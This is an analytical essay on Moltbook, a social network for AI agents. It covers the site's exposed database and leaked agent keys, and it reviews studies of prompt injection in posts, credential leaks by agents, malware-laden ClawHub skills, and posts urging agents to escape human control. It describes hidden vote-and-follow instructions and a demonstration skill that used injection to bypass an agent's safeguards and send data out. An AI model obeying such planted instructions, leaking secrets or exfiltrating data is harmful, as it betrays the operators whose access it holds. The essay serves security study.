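Row-level security is supposed to protect the data by limiting which records (rows) each visitor may read or change. One rule might let everybody read a post, and another might let only two agents read the messages between them. With these rules on, a stranger who uses the public key to request the agents' secret API keys gets an error or an empty list. Moltbook had no working rules of this kind, so the same request returned all the secret keys, as if an administrator had made it.

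O'Reilly said that two database commands would have protected the agents' keys, according to 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. He also said the mistake is easy to make with Supabase, which appeals to vibe coders because they can set up a database by clicking through menus, without typing a command.

Schlicht said that an AI had written all of Moltbook's code. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that his team had found the same fault in many other vibe-coded applications. Schlicht's reliance on AI to write the code is therefore a likely cause, though neither Nagli nor O'Reilly compared vibe-coded applications with hand-coded ones.

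### Two discoveries

O'Reilly had already contacted Schlicht about an earlier weakness, apparently the one behind the Grok trick, and offered to help fix it. By his account, Schlicht answered, "I'm just going to give everything to AI", so O'Reilly sent instructions for the AI to follow. Schlicht did not reply again for a day, during which O'Reilly came across the open database. He showed it to 404 Media, whose reporter saw the list of agents' keys and, with permission, used the access to change O'Reilly's Moltbook account. 404 Media published the story on 31 January.

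Wiz's researchers found the public key within minutes of browsing the site. Their first test request returned the API keys of some of Moltbook's most popular agents. They then worked out what else the database contained, partly by guessing table names and reading error messages that suggested the correct ones. They counted about 4.75 million exposed records. In its post, Wiz credits O'Reilly with discovering the same fault and says its own discovery was independent.

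The two reports agree that every agent's key was exposed, and they agree on the cause. 404 Media also tested the access itself, so there is little reason to doubt the basic facts.

### What strangers could read

The most damaging table listed the agents, with an API key for each of about 1.5 million accounts. Anyone who copied a key could post, comment and send messages as that agent. One key belonged to the agent of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had praised Moltbook on X. O'Reilly worried that somebody could use it to publish scams or fake opinions about AI safety in Karpathy's name.

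The same table included the codes that operators use to claim their agents, so a stranger could have become the official operator of an unclaimed account. O'Reilly put the number of unclaimed accounts at 1.47 million in Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*.

Published totals for the exposed email addresses range from 30,000 to 35,000. Wiz found 29,631 in a list of people who had signed up for early access to a planned Moltbook product for developers. A Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2026) gives the number of operators' addresses as more than 6,000. The two groups add up to about 35,600, so Wiz's headline figure of 35,000 probably covers both. The 30,000 in Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* appears to count only the sign-ups. Most of the addresses therefore came from people who may never have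 run an agent on the site. Only about a third of the 17,000 operators had an address on file, which fits the suspicion that Moltbook added its email confirmation later.

Wiz could also read 4,060 private conversations between agents, which Moltbook stored without encryption. In some, agents had sent each other keys to outside services, including OpenAI's. Moltbook could not cancel those keys by fixing its database, so their owners had to find out about the leak and replace them.

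### Three hours of repairs

Wiz published a timeline of its exchange with Moltbook's maintainer. The repair was complete three hours and twelve minutes after first contact, on a Saturday night in Europe.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts the maintainer by private message on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that the table of agents is open |
| 23:29 | A first repair closes the tables of agents, operators and site administrators |
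| 1 February, 00:13 | A second repair closes private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still edit posts |
| 00:44 | A third repair blocks the editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, among them the sign-up addresses |
| 01:00 | A final repair closes the remaining tables |

The first two repairs dealt with private information. Nobody had closed the table of posts because posts were already public, so strangers could still change them. Wiz tested this by replacing the title and text of an existing post with a notice about the test. The third repair then blocked such changes, which also prevented Nagli from restoring the original text. Moltbook deleted the post a few hours later.

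The timeline shows when the exposure ended but not when it began. If the access rules had been missing since the site opened, which seems likely, strangers could have edited posts for three to four days.

Closing the database did not cancel any keys already copied. O'Reilly told Gizmodo he assumed the old keys still worked, because replacing them would lock out every agent and Moltbook might have no way to send out new ones. Moltbook did replace all the keys when it restarted on 3 February. Until then, someone with a copied key could have kept posting as another person's agent whenever the site was accepting posts.

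### Eighty-eight agents each

Wiz found about 17,000 operators in the database. For 1.5 million agents, that is an average of 88 per operator, but a typical operator probably did not have close to that many.

Because registration required no credentials, an account could exist without any operator on record. Operators presumably entered the database when they claimed an agent. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that only a little over 16,000 of the 1.5 million accounts had been through this step, which is almost the same as the number of operators. The simplest reading is that some 17,000 people had about one claimed agent each and that nearly 1.5 million other accounts had no known operator at all. (The small surplus of operators may be people who had not finished claiming, or the two counts may come from different hours.)

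Later data support the same conclusion. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X handles linked to agents' profiles, and 99.99% of them had exactly one agent, leaving roughly ten with more than one. A person can own several X accounts, and Moltbook's claiming process may have discouraged people from linking more than one agent to a handle. The true number of agents per person could therefore be somewhat higher, but it would have to be far higher to reach 88.

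The unclaimed accounts most likely came from scripts. Moltbook set no limit on how many accounts anyone could register, so a short program could create them in a loop. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* reports that Nagli said on X he had registered 500,000 accounts himself with a single agent, and NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* cites his complaint about the missing limit. If Wiz's total included those accounts, they made up a third of all registered accounts, and the ratio falls from 88 to about 59 without them. Removing the million he later mentioned to Huamani instead would lower it to 29, although some of those accounts may date from after Wiz's count.

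The speed of growth also suggests scripts, since the registered total rose about 45-fold between 30 January and 1 February.

Few of these accounts wrote posts. Platformer reported 1.5 million agents and just over 124,000 posts in the site's first days. Even if each post came from a different agent, more than nine in ten accounts had never posted. Measurements of active agents give similar shares. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds that weekly active agents peaked at nearly 124,000 during the launch period. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counts 175,036 agents that posted or commented in the 61 days to 29 March, about 6% of the registered total that month.

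So the ratio mostly measures how easy it was to register accounts. The number of active agents per operator was needed to understand who was writing on Moltbook. The database might have supplied it, because O'Reilly saw that it recorded which operator owned each agent. Wiz did not publish that number and has deleted the data it accessed.

### "Fleets of bots"

Wiz drew a stronger conclusion from its count: "The revolutionary AI social network was largely humans operating fleets of bots." This is partly right about the registered accounts, since bulk registration probably created most of them. But the number of claimed agents suggests that thousands of people had one agent each and an unknown, possibly small number of people ran registration scripts, whereas Wiz's statement implies that thousands of people each ran a fleet.

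The ratio does not support the sentence as a description of the posts. Every agent on Moltbook was supposed to have an operator, so finding 17,000 operators is no evidence that they wrote or ordered what their agents posted. An operator with one agent can dictate every word it publishes, but an operator with 88 would struggle to do that and would probably leave most of the writing to the models, while steering all the agents through similar settings. If the ratio really was 88 to 1, that would be a reason to expect operators to have written less of the content themselves.

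Later in its post, Wiz is milder, describing the agents as "associated with" roughly 17,000 human accounts and treating the ratio as a lesson about unreliable participation figures. It also attributes the missing checks to how new this kind of site was. Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak made a narrower claim to Reuters that the evidence fully supports: "There was no verification of identity." Nobody could tell whether an account belonged to an agent or a person.

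The stronger version of the claim spread. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, wrote that Wiz had found the "vast majority" of the agents "were not autonomous at all". Wiz had not tested whether any agent was acting on its own. Researchers repeated the ratio too. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* says that 17,000 people controlled the registered agents, "averaging 88 agents per person", and Li gives the same ratio. All three got the number from Wiz, so they don't independently confirm it.

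Some people ran groups of accounts. Li found agents with numbered names, like those a script would generate, and four accounts that together wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February. These four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in that part of Li's data. Their comments often appeared within seconds of one another on the same post, which suggests that one person or program controlled them, although the text was more varied than Li expected from a single controller. A few accounts can evidently write much of the site's content while hundreds of thousands of others never post, which is another reason not to infer who wrote the content from the number of registered accounts.

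### Posts and votes from the exposed days

The write access matters more directly for establishing who wrote what. An account name is normally some evidence of a post's source. Until the repairs, however, a stranger could post under any agent's name with a copied key, or replace the text of a post that the agent had already published. A reader who found a post on Moltbook could confirm that it existed, but not that the named agent had written it. Editing is another possible explanation for the post that Harlan Stewart could not find.

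Votes and karma were also open to tampering, and Wiz says its discovery puts their integrity in question for the whole period. The sample record in its post belongs to an agent called KingMolt, which had 502,223 karma but only 18 followers. That combination is very odd, and somebody may well have inflated the score. They could have done this without the database if they could register unlimited accounts and vote with them. Either way, a high score from January is poor evidence that many agents liked a post, and this includes the scores in the list of top posts from 31 January.

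Nobody has shown that anyone abused the access. The edits on record are Wiz's test and 404 Media's change to O'Reilly's account, and neither report names an operator whose agent a stranger had hijacked. This is weak evidence that no abuse occurred, because an outsider looking at the database could not easily tell an agent's own post from one someone else had sent with its key. Moltbook may have had access logs that would show whether this happened, but it has not published any. 404 Media concluded that it was impossible to know how many of the posts came from AI. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026) repeats this and blames the open database.

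People did not need the open database to plant a startling post. They could register their own agent and write the text themselves, which was easier than taking over someone else's agent and remained possible after the repairs. The open database mattered most when someone wanted to post as a particular agent, such as Karpathy's, or alter a post that already had readers. In *Agents run amok*, an analysis for the identity-security company Okta, Kirk (2026) gives the example of taking over a popular agent to promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency.

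How much the open database affects later research depends on what a study measures and when its posts were written. The roughly 124,000 posts that Platformer reported equal about 9% of the 1,312,238 that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected up to 9 March, so most of their data comes from after the repair. A single edit could ruin a case study, but it would take thousands to move an average noticeably. Studies of the first days are much more exposed to tampering. Li describes an analysis in which the Network Contagion Research Institute examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days and judged it "fundamentally ambiguous" whether people or agents had written them.

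*Behind the Prompt* (2026) covers 51.7% of the posts from the first twelve days and assumes that every poster was an AI agent, on the grounds that Moltbook verified identity through X. That assumption fails for the days before the reset, even for claimed agents, because a stranger with a copied key could post as one without changing its link to X. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* makes the safer assumption that people could also take part.

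## Attacks on agents carried by posts and add-ons

Repairing the database and replacing the keys kept strangers out of other people's accounts, but agents still read whatever strangers posted. A malicious post could do more than mislead its reader, because the reader was often a personal assistant that had access to its operator's files, passwords and messaging accounts and could act on what it read without asking anyone. Nathan Hamiel, a security researcher quoted by Fortune, described such systems as "operating as 'you'".

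The main danger is prompt injection, in which someone plants text for an agent to read and mistake for an instruction. It works because a language model receives everything as text and has no reliable way to tell instructions from other content. When an agent visits Moltbook, the model's input may include the operator's persona file, the site's instructions and a stranger's post. If the post contains a request addressed to agents, the model may treat it as part of its job and issue a command, which the agent's software then carries out with whatever permissions the operator has granted.

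On a forum of agents, an attack can also spread. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that bots take each other's output as input, so an agent that repeats a hostile post passes it on. Willison considered prompt injection the most obvious risk. According to Fortune, he thought Moltbook was the likeliest current project to end like the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overrode engineers' safety warnings.

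There is strong evidence that hostile text was present on Moltbook, and some good evidence that agents could be made to obey such text. Discussions of this risk often conflate these claims with a third, that agents on Moltbook did obey it and harmed their operators. The main studies of the site did not measure harm to operators.

### How much of the text was hostile

*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) reports an early count made at Simula, a research laboratory in Oslo, when the site was three days old. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) and *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) use the public archive that the Simula researchers started, so the three studies share a source of data. For *When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs collected posts separately through Moltbook's API.

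| Study | Sample | Dates (2026) | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | 28–31 January | Embedded instructions to agents | 2.6% |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | not stated | Any word from a list of instruction words | 18.4% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | 28 January–13 February | Toxic, manipulative or malicious text | 18.28% |
| 10a Labs | same posts | same dates | Malicious text only | 1.48% |
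| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments | 28 January–5 February | Text matching one of seven kinds of attack | 3.3% |

The 18.4% and 18.28% figures are nearly identical but unrelated. Manik and Wang counted any post that contained at least one term from a list that included "use", "should" and "how to". This method would count advice to back up one's files but miss a hostile post that avoided the listed words. Their figure is surprisingly low for such common words, perhaps because many posts were very short or not in English. It measures how often agents wrote in the language of advice and instructions, whatever the intent.

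10a Labs got its figure by having a language model sort posts by harm, and people checked about 400 of them. Most of the total comes from the "manipulative" category, which covers fear appeals, flattery and anti-human rhetoric and makes up 12.88% of posts. 10a Labs acknowledges that this category may be too broad. A gloomy essay about humans could fall into it even if it contained no instructions for agents.

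The malicious category is narrower, and a security specialist reviewed the posts in it. They included direct requests for agents' secret keys, calls to install skills from unknown sites, and offers of free use of a Claude model through a stranger's server, which could have let the stranger read everything the agent sent.

Riegler and Gautam's figure of 2.6%, or 506 posts, is the closest to a rate of prompt injection, although their report barely describes how they detected these posts. About 60 came from one account, thehackerman, and were nearly all copies of one text. It contained a request, hidden between tags, for agents to upvote the post and follow another account, Hackerclaw. The aim was apparently to gain karma and followers, since the text included no request for passwords or files.

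10a Labs later found that the two accounts had posted far more than this, with 7,179 posts on 31 January alone. The posts belonged to two campaigns, probably run by a single operator with a script. One campaign repeated a slogan beginning "Karma for Karma" 5,295 times, including 4,999 times in one minute. The other consisted of 1,884 posts with embedded requests for votes and follows, like those Riegler and Gautam had seen. If their sample had included all 1,884, their figure would have been around 10% instead of 2.6%.

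The same campaign shows that 10a Labs' 1.48% is not a rate of prompt injection either. The largest group of similar posts in the malicious category contains only about 207, so the classifier must have put most of the campaign's 1,884 posts in another category, presumably "manipulative".

Zhang and colleagues searched for fixed patterns and found 15,915 attacks, which they report as about 4% of all content, although their totals give 3.3%. They labelled only 3.7% of the attacks as prompt injection, or about 0.1% of all posts and comments. Most of the rest were commands for Moltbook's API or attempts at persuasion. The labels are loose, since their example of prompt injection is a bug report about the voting system that included working code for exploiting the bug. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a self-published study, reports injection attempts in 10.07% of items. The difference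 between the two rates reflects the choice of detector and sample more than any change on the site.

The studies agree that people were behind some of the worst accounts. Riegler and Gautam report that an agent named AdolfHitler made 17 of the 28 attempts (61%) to plant API commands in comments. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that this agent and thehackerman "were instructed to have this behaviour". He doesn't explain how he knows, but the names and the mass copying make it very plausible.

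Most of the 1.5 million registered agent accounts had no known operator and had never posted, so there was probably no working agent behind them. This weakens the Simula report's warning that the registered agents were a possible "dormant botnet" that prompt injection could activate.

### How other agents answered

Manik and Wang also sorted 5,712 comments by keyword into endorsements, warnings, insults and everything else. Most fell into the last group. Warnings were more common under posts containing instruction words than under other posts, and endorsements were slightly less common. Manik and Wang interpret this as agents policing one another without human oversight.

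The pattern may have a simpler cause. Posts with words such as "run" and "execute" are more likely to be technical, and replies to technical posts are more likely to contain "risky" or "unsafe", even when they aren't meant as warnings. Manik and Wang's data also probably miss most of the replies, since Moltbook reported 232,813 comments when it had 44,091 posts.

Zhang and colleagues classed 7.5% of replies to the attacks they had detected as defensive, 4.9% as compliant and 17% as treating the attack as a philosophical topic. They conclude that agents are more vulnerable to persuasion than to hidden commands, citing the top-scoring posts, which urged agents to free themselves from human control. But replies are a poor measure of influence, because an agent can agree with a post in a comment without acting on it, or obey it without commenting. Scores are no better, since the purge manifesto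 had 65,306 upvotes in Riegler and Gautam's report and a score of 190 in Zhang and colleagues' later copy of the archive.

### Cryptocurrency scams

Riegler and Gautam found 3,830 posts about cryptocurrency, or 19.3% of their sample. The count includes ordinary discussion of trading, so the label "Crypto/Financial Scams" in their summary of risks is too broad. Only 198 posts (1% of the sample) matched several signs of a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters talk up a coin to raise its price and then sell their own holdings. These matches are suspicious but don't prove fraud.

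Much of the promotion was repetitive. Zhang and colleagues found the same text for minting a token called CLAW posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names. In 10a Labs' malicious category, the largest group was a trading-signal scam from two accounts, while 112 other accounts posted scam links about once each. Those 112 accounts could belong to separate operators or to one person using disposable accounts.

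An agent can lose money to a scam only if it controls some, for example through a digital wallet. Gautam warns that other agents could influence such an agent to misuse its access. Simula's article says operators may lose money as a result, but it doesn't report any actual loss.

### Skills that carried malware

Skills gave attackers a more direct route, because operators install them on purpose. OpenClaw users can get them from ClawHub, a public marketplace separate from Moltbook. A skill can look harmless because it can consist entirely of written instructions. In *From magic to malware*, an article for the password-manager company 1Password, Meller (2026) argues that such a skill works as an installer, since people and agents tend to carry out the setup steps they read.

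Meller found that the most downloaded skill on ClawHub at the time, supposedly for using Twitter, began by requiring an extra component. The link for that component led through several stages to a program that steals passwords, browser sessions and keys from Macs. He submitted the program to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, which identified it as an infostealer.

This was part of a wider campaign. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which tried to install the same Mac infostealer. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) also described hundreds of actively malicious skills on 2 February. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), by 5 February another security team had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, including 677 to a single account. Publishing a skill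 required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

These findings are firmer than the percentages for Moltbook posts because analysts could examine the malware itself. Automatic scanning of skills is much less certain. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a study that compared three scanners on 67,453 submissions. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, more than 80% were flagged by only one and 0.69% by all three. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) explains that scanning is difficult partly because a skill's plain-language instructions may be dangerous, as well as its code.

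Chang, Narajala and Habler published the best-known criticism of OpenClaw on the blog of the network-equipment company Cisco. They ran a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" and concluded that OpenClaw "fails decisively". The skill contained instructions for the agent to send data to an outside server without the user's knowledge, and it used prompt injection to bypass the agent's safety guidelines. Cisco's scanner listed nine problems, two of them critical. The post also introduced the scanner, so Cisco had a product to promote, though an open-source one.

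The skill in Cisco's account was a demonstration by Jamieson O'Reilly, the hacker who had also found the open database, and it showed users a message that they had been hacked "harmlessly", 404 Media reported. Cisco's account doesn't mention that he made it. He had used a script to add 4,000 downloads to its count so that it would look trustworthy. ClawHub did not check for repeated downloads by the same person, he told The Stack. The skill is therefore good evidence that OpenClaw could be made to follow hostile instructions, but not that criminals had written them. Because download counts could be inflated this way, the top ranking of the skill Meller found doesn't show how many people installed it.

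ClawHub later added two scanners. In an analysis covering February to May, Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. Two delivered Mac infostealers, and one had evaded both scanners. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

Agents also discussed the problem on Moltbook. In 10a Labs' analysis of 4,943 heavily commented posts, security incidents and malicious skills were the third-largest topic, with 113 posts.

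### Whether agents obeyed, and what harm followed

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports the most direct test on Moltbook itself. Researchers at the security company Zenity published posts linking to a harmless page of their own. In less than a week, they logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. The test probably took place in mid-February or later, because the researchers mention posts that had stayed at the top of the feed for over 17 days.

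The number of addresses is only a rough count of agents, because an agent whose address changed would be counted twice and several agents on one network might be counted once. Zenity treats every visit as an agent's decision to follow the link, but people or programs collecting Moltbook posts could also have opened it. Still, some of the visits very likely came from agents, especially since Zenity's own test agents sometimes followed such links.

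Opening a link is also a minor action for an assistant that browses the web. Zenity argues that an attacker could have asked agents to do something much worse, and in earlier research it had used prompt injection to take full control of a computer running OpenClaw. The two results make a serious attack through Moltbook credible. They don't show what share of agents would have given up a password, because Zenity didn't ask for one.

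Simple injections were largely ineffective in trials with agents running on GPT and Claude models, as The Decoder also reported. The agents skipped or even downvoted posts that looked like spam. The hidden requests from thehackerman were similarly crude. The number of hostile posts is therefore a poor guide to how many agents obeyed one.

Some agents did reveal private information. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) examines 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first twelve days and reports API keys, passwords and the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings in the format of an API key, though some may be placeholders or made up. Any real credentials would have put operators at risk, whether an attacker had asked for them or the agent had been careless, but neither study traces a theft to them.

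Showing that a post harmed an operator would require connecting a loss to a command the agent issued after reading that post, and the records of those commands are on operators' machines. 10a Labs states that it did not try to measure compromise, and Manik and Wang had no data on whether agents carried out the instructions they counted. There is more direct evidence of malicious code running in an attack that reached OpenClaw but did not depend on an agent reading anything on Moltbook. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* reports that attackers stole the credentials of the maintainer of Axios, a widely used software library, and published a version containing malicious code. A security firm then found traces of that code running on affected machines.

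## What agents wrote about, from crawls of the site

People shared the famous posts because they were startling, and the security studies focused on hostile text. To find out what agents usually wrote, researchers crawled Moltbook, using software to collect its public posts and comments in bulk. Most of the crawls cover the first two weeks. The ordinary posts they collected were calmer, more repetitive and more commercial than the famous ones. Estimates of the total number of posts vary widely between crawls.

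### The datasets and their gaps

Brach and colleagues call their dataset the Moltbook Files and compare it with five others, three of which contain the posts themselves. The earliest ends on 31 January, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to study harmful content in *Humans welcome to observe*. The second is from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, and the third is the Simula researchers' archive, which is still growing. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed a separate public snapshot from about a week after the launch (this Li is not the author of *The Moltbook Illusion*). *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* uses two collections made a week apart.

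| Dataset | Posts | Comments | Dates (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | about 44,000 | none | 27–31 January |
| Li and colleagues | 122,438 | not stated | to 4 February |
| Brach and colleagues | 232,497 | 2.2 million | 27 January–7 February |
| *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* | about 760,000 | 3.08 million | 27 January–9 February |
| *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* | 236,104 | 1.55 million | 27 January–16 February |
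| Simula archive | 2.73 million | 1.34 million | continuing |

The crawls' post totals are inconsistent. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* has more than three times as many posts as the Moltbook Files, although its window is only two days longer. Those two days included a surge of spam, but *Informal Learners* counted only 79,227 posts for 7–9 February, including spam, which is far too few to explain the gap. Brach and colleagues aimed for near-complete coverage by paging through Moltbook's three public lists (top, new and most discussed) until each ran out, but the lists may not have included every post. The 236,104 posts in *Informal Learners* were likewise everything the API would return on 16 February, yet the home page in its screenshot displays a count of more than 1.5 million.

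Comments are even less complete. Brach and colleagues give an average of 56.7 comments per post in *general*, the largest submolt. That would come to about 9 million comments in *general* alone, four times as many as their whole dataset contains, so the average presumably comes from the counter Moltbook shows on each post.

Moltbook also deleted posts, so crawls covering the same days can differ depending on when they were run. *Informal Learners* collected posts on 9 February and again on 16 February, and 57,093 posts from the first collection were missing from the second. Most of the missing posts (86.8%) matched spam keywords, chiefly for minting cryptocurrency tokens. Spam made up 2.1% of the surviving posts, but 18.6% when the deleted posts are included. The true share could be higher, because the first collection had only 93,171 posts and the comparison can't detect deletions of posts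 outside it.

Brach and colleagues filtered for spam by looking for words and phrases repeated within a text. This removed only 46 of almost 2.7 million text fields and missed copies of the same post. When they later compared posts by meaning, they found that about 16% were exact duplicates, which they attribute to agents posting from templates.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, ending on the morning of 31 January. *Informal Learners* counted 38,732 posts that day, the most in the site's first eleven days, so the earlier crawl misses a large part of the launch.

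### The main subjects

Li and colleagues classified posts by their titles. They dropped titles that were a single word or not in English, which left 106,136 posts. A program then grouped titles with similar meanings into 150 clusters. Two of the researchers read keywords and sample posts from each cluster, named it, and combined the clusters into six themes. The team also ran a sentiment classifier on the text of the posts. Posts not counted as positive or negative in the table below were neutral.

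| Theme | Share of posts | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and identity | 30.9% | 13.8% | 10.8% |
| Code and infrastructure | 22.0% | 23.1% | 12.2% |
| Tokens, trading and markets | 18.0% | 19.2% | 8.8% |
| Greetings and community | 15.7% | 56.2% | 5.7% |
| Security | 8.0% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| Helping people | 5.4% | 52.8% | 7.6% |

The share for tokens and trading is probably about right, since it is close to the 19.3% that Riegler and Gautam found for cryptocurrency in an earlier, smaller sample. The share for consciousness depends much more on the method. This kind of clustering assigns every title to a theme, and the consciousness theme is broad. It includes posts about waking without memories and reading one's own diary, as well as posts about whether agents have experiences. Exame searched for terms related to consciousness and existence and found them in only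 5.4% of its early sample, but a keyword search misses posts that discuss the subject in other words. The share of posts about consciousness in a narrow sense is therefore probably between the two figures.

Brach and colleagues used a similar method and found more than 60 topics. Token minting is first on their list, and this method normally puts the largest topic first. Self-introductions, memory files and security come next. Crustafarianism is thirteenth, with words such as "sacred", "church" and "covenant". Neither study lists secret communication or hostility to people among the main subjects, though a few hundred such posts could easily have been grouped into a larger cluster.

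Ordinary posts often described the agents' work. *Informal Learners* quotes one by an agent whose operator, a family doctor, asked for a daily medical newsletter as a podcast for the drive to work. The agent describes how they built a skill to produce it. Another post explains a job that starts every 15 minutes, reads a plan, does the next item and writes a new plan when no items are left. The podcast post was popular, with 2,413 upvotes, but it was not the kind people shared as a sign of an AI uprising.

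About 70% of the posts that Li and colleagues classified were in *general*, but this is weak evidence of what agents preferred, because *general* was the default in Moltbook's instructions. Agents that chose another submolt mostly kept to its subject. Brach and colleagues classified 93% of the posts in *security* under their security topic, and Li and colleagues found that 73% of those in *philosophy* were about consciousness and identity.

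### Tone and toxicity

Most posts were neutral in tone. Li and colleagues classed 64.7% as neutral, 25.4% as positive and 9.9% as negative. Brach and colleagues, using a different classifier on a larger sample, classed 66.6% as neutral, 19.5% as positive and 13.9% as negative. They also classified posts by main emotion, and curiosity was the most common after neutral, at 10.4%. Anger was the main emotion in only 63 posts and fear in 258, out of more than 200,000.

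Li and colleagues describe posts about identity as showing "existential anxiety" and agents grappling with the gaps between sessions. But their emotion classifier labelled 88.8% of these posts neutral, with fear in 2.0% and sadness in 0.2%. The agents wrote about losing their memories in much the same tone as they wrote about markets, although the classifier may miss dread expressed in calm, abstract language.

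Brach and colleagues say that a community's subject barely affects its tone, but the share of positive posts in the table above ranges from 12% to 56% by theme. The two results are compatible because Brach and colleagues compared submolts, most of which mix several kinds of post, while Li and colleagues compared themes, one of which consists largely of greetings. A greeting such as "Happy to be here!" counts as positive wherever it is posted. The positive tone was mostly in introductions and offers of help.

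Toxicity differs from negative tone. Jiang and colleagues measured toxicity by subject, and Brach and colleagues summarise the result as toxicity localised in political and economic discussion. The market theme has fewer negative posts than average, which is consistent with this because a message promoting a worthless token is usually cheerful. Crude abuse was very rare. The blocklist that Brach and colleagues used for slurs and other disallowed content removed only 91 text fields. The harmful content in the toxicity studies is therefore mostly manipulation and scams, as it was in 10a Labs' analysis.

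Jiang and colleagues report on their project page that 66.71% of posts in the busiest hour of 31 January were classified as harmful. They write that crowding "amplifies risk", since harmful posts took up a larger share of busier hours, and they link the peak to discussion of identity and morals. A simpler explanation is that one person's script produced the peak. The "Karma for Karma" campaign made 4,999 posts in one minute that day, about three times the day's hourly average for the whole site. If the crawl included these posts, they almost certainly created the busiest hour, and if the classifier labelled them manipulative, they would also account for many of the harmful posts.

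### Repetition and variety

Two studies appear to disagree about how repetitive the agents' writing was. Li and colleagues found that about 82% of the words in a typical post were different from one another, and concluded that agents rarely used formulaic phrasing. Brach and colleagues divided the number of different words in their whole dataset (170,419) by the total number of words (23.2 million), got 0.007, and concluded that the language was highly repetitive.

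Neither ratio is good evidence for the conclusion drawn from it. The median post was only 69 words long, which left little room for repetition. In a very large dataset, the ratio is always low because common words keep recurring while new ones become scarce. The first ratio also doesn't measure whether posts resemble each other. The share of exact duplicates, about 16%, is a better measure, though it doesn't show how varied the other posts were.

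About 13% of posts contained a link, most often to Moltbook itself. Brach and colleagues take this as a sign that agents were advertising their own earlier posts. *Informal Learners* reports that agents began calling generic, inauthentic posters "LinkedIn Molty".

### The same communities on Reddit

A flat tone might only reflect the subjects, since people also write neutrally about software and trading. Goyal and colleagues controlled for this by comparing five communities that exist under the same name on Moltbook and Reddit: *consciousness*, *philosophy*, *technology*, *trading* and *offmychest*, where people confide personal troubles. Their data, from 27 January to 9 February, contain 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit.

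Agents on Moltbook used fewer emotional words than people did in Reddit posts on matched subjects. In a count using a standard dictionary that assigns words to categories such as anger or insight, words for negative emotion made up 1.0% of the text in Moltbook posts and 2.9% in Reddit posts. Positive words made up 3.2% and 4.6%. Slang and swearing were almost absent from the Moltbook posts.

Moltbook and Reddit posts differed most in their use of first-person singular pronouns such as "I" and "my", which made up 1.8% of the text on Moltbook and 6.6% on Reddit. The gap is about one standard deviation, which is large for a comparison of this kind. Moltbook is known for musings about the self, but an agent can write a long essay on machine identity in general terms, while a person describing a bad week will say "I" in nearly every sentence. "We" was about twice as common in Moltbook posts as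 in Reddit posts.

Agents also used longer words and a more formal style. By one readability formula, readers would need more than twice as many years of schooling to understand their posts as to understand Reddit posts. Goyal and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence, because the formula is unreliable on short texts. Using other formulas, Li and colleagues and Brach and colleagues both placed the typical Moltbook post at roughly the reading level of a 14- to 16-year-old.

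The comparison also found that questions were 42% more common in Moltbook posts than in Reddit posts in the five matched communities. This corrects a claim in *Informal Learners*, which found about nine statements for every question among post titles and contrasted this with question-driven human learning communities, but had no matched human sample. The measures differ, since *Informal Learners* looked for a question mark in the title and the comparison covered the whole text, but agents do not seem to have asked unusually few questions.

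Goyal and colleagues then tested whether agents and people meant the same things by the same words. They chose 15 important terms for each community, such as "grief" for *offmychest*, and represented each use of a term as a vector that depends on the surrounding words. They averaged the vectors for each site and measured the cosine distance between the two averages, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as the contexts diverge. The distance was 0.345 for *offmychest*, 0.236 for *philosophy*, 0.169 for *technology*, and about 0.077 for both *consciousness* and *trading*.

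Agents came closest to human usage when writing about consciousness, one of the subjects that had made them look most alien. Goyal and colleagues suggest that models have read a great deal of philosophy of mind and reproduce its vocabulary accurately. This is plausible, and it means that training text would lead us to expect fluent posts about consciousness whether or not the agents are conscious. Personal distress is harder to reproduce, but *offmychest* was the only emotional community in the study, so the result may not hold for others.

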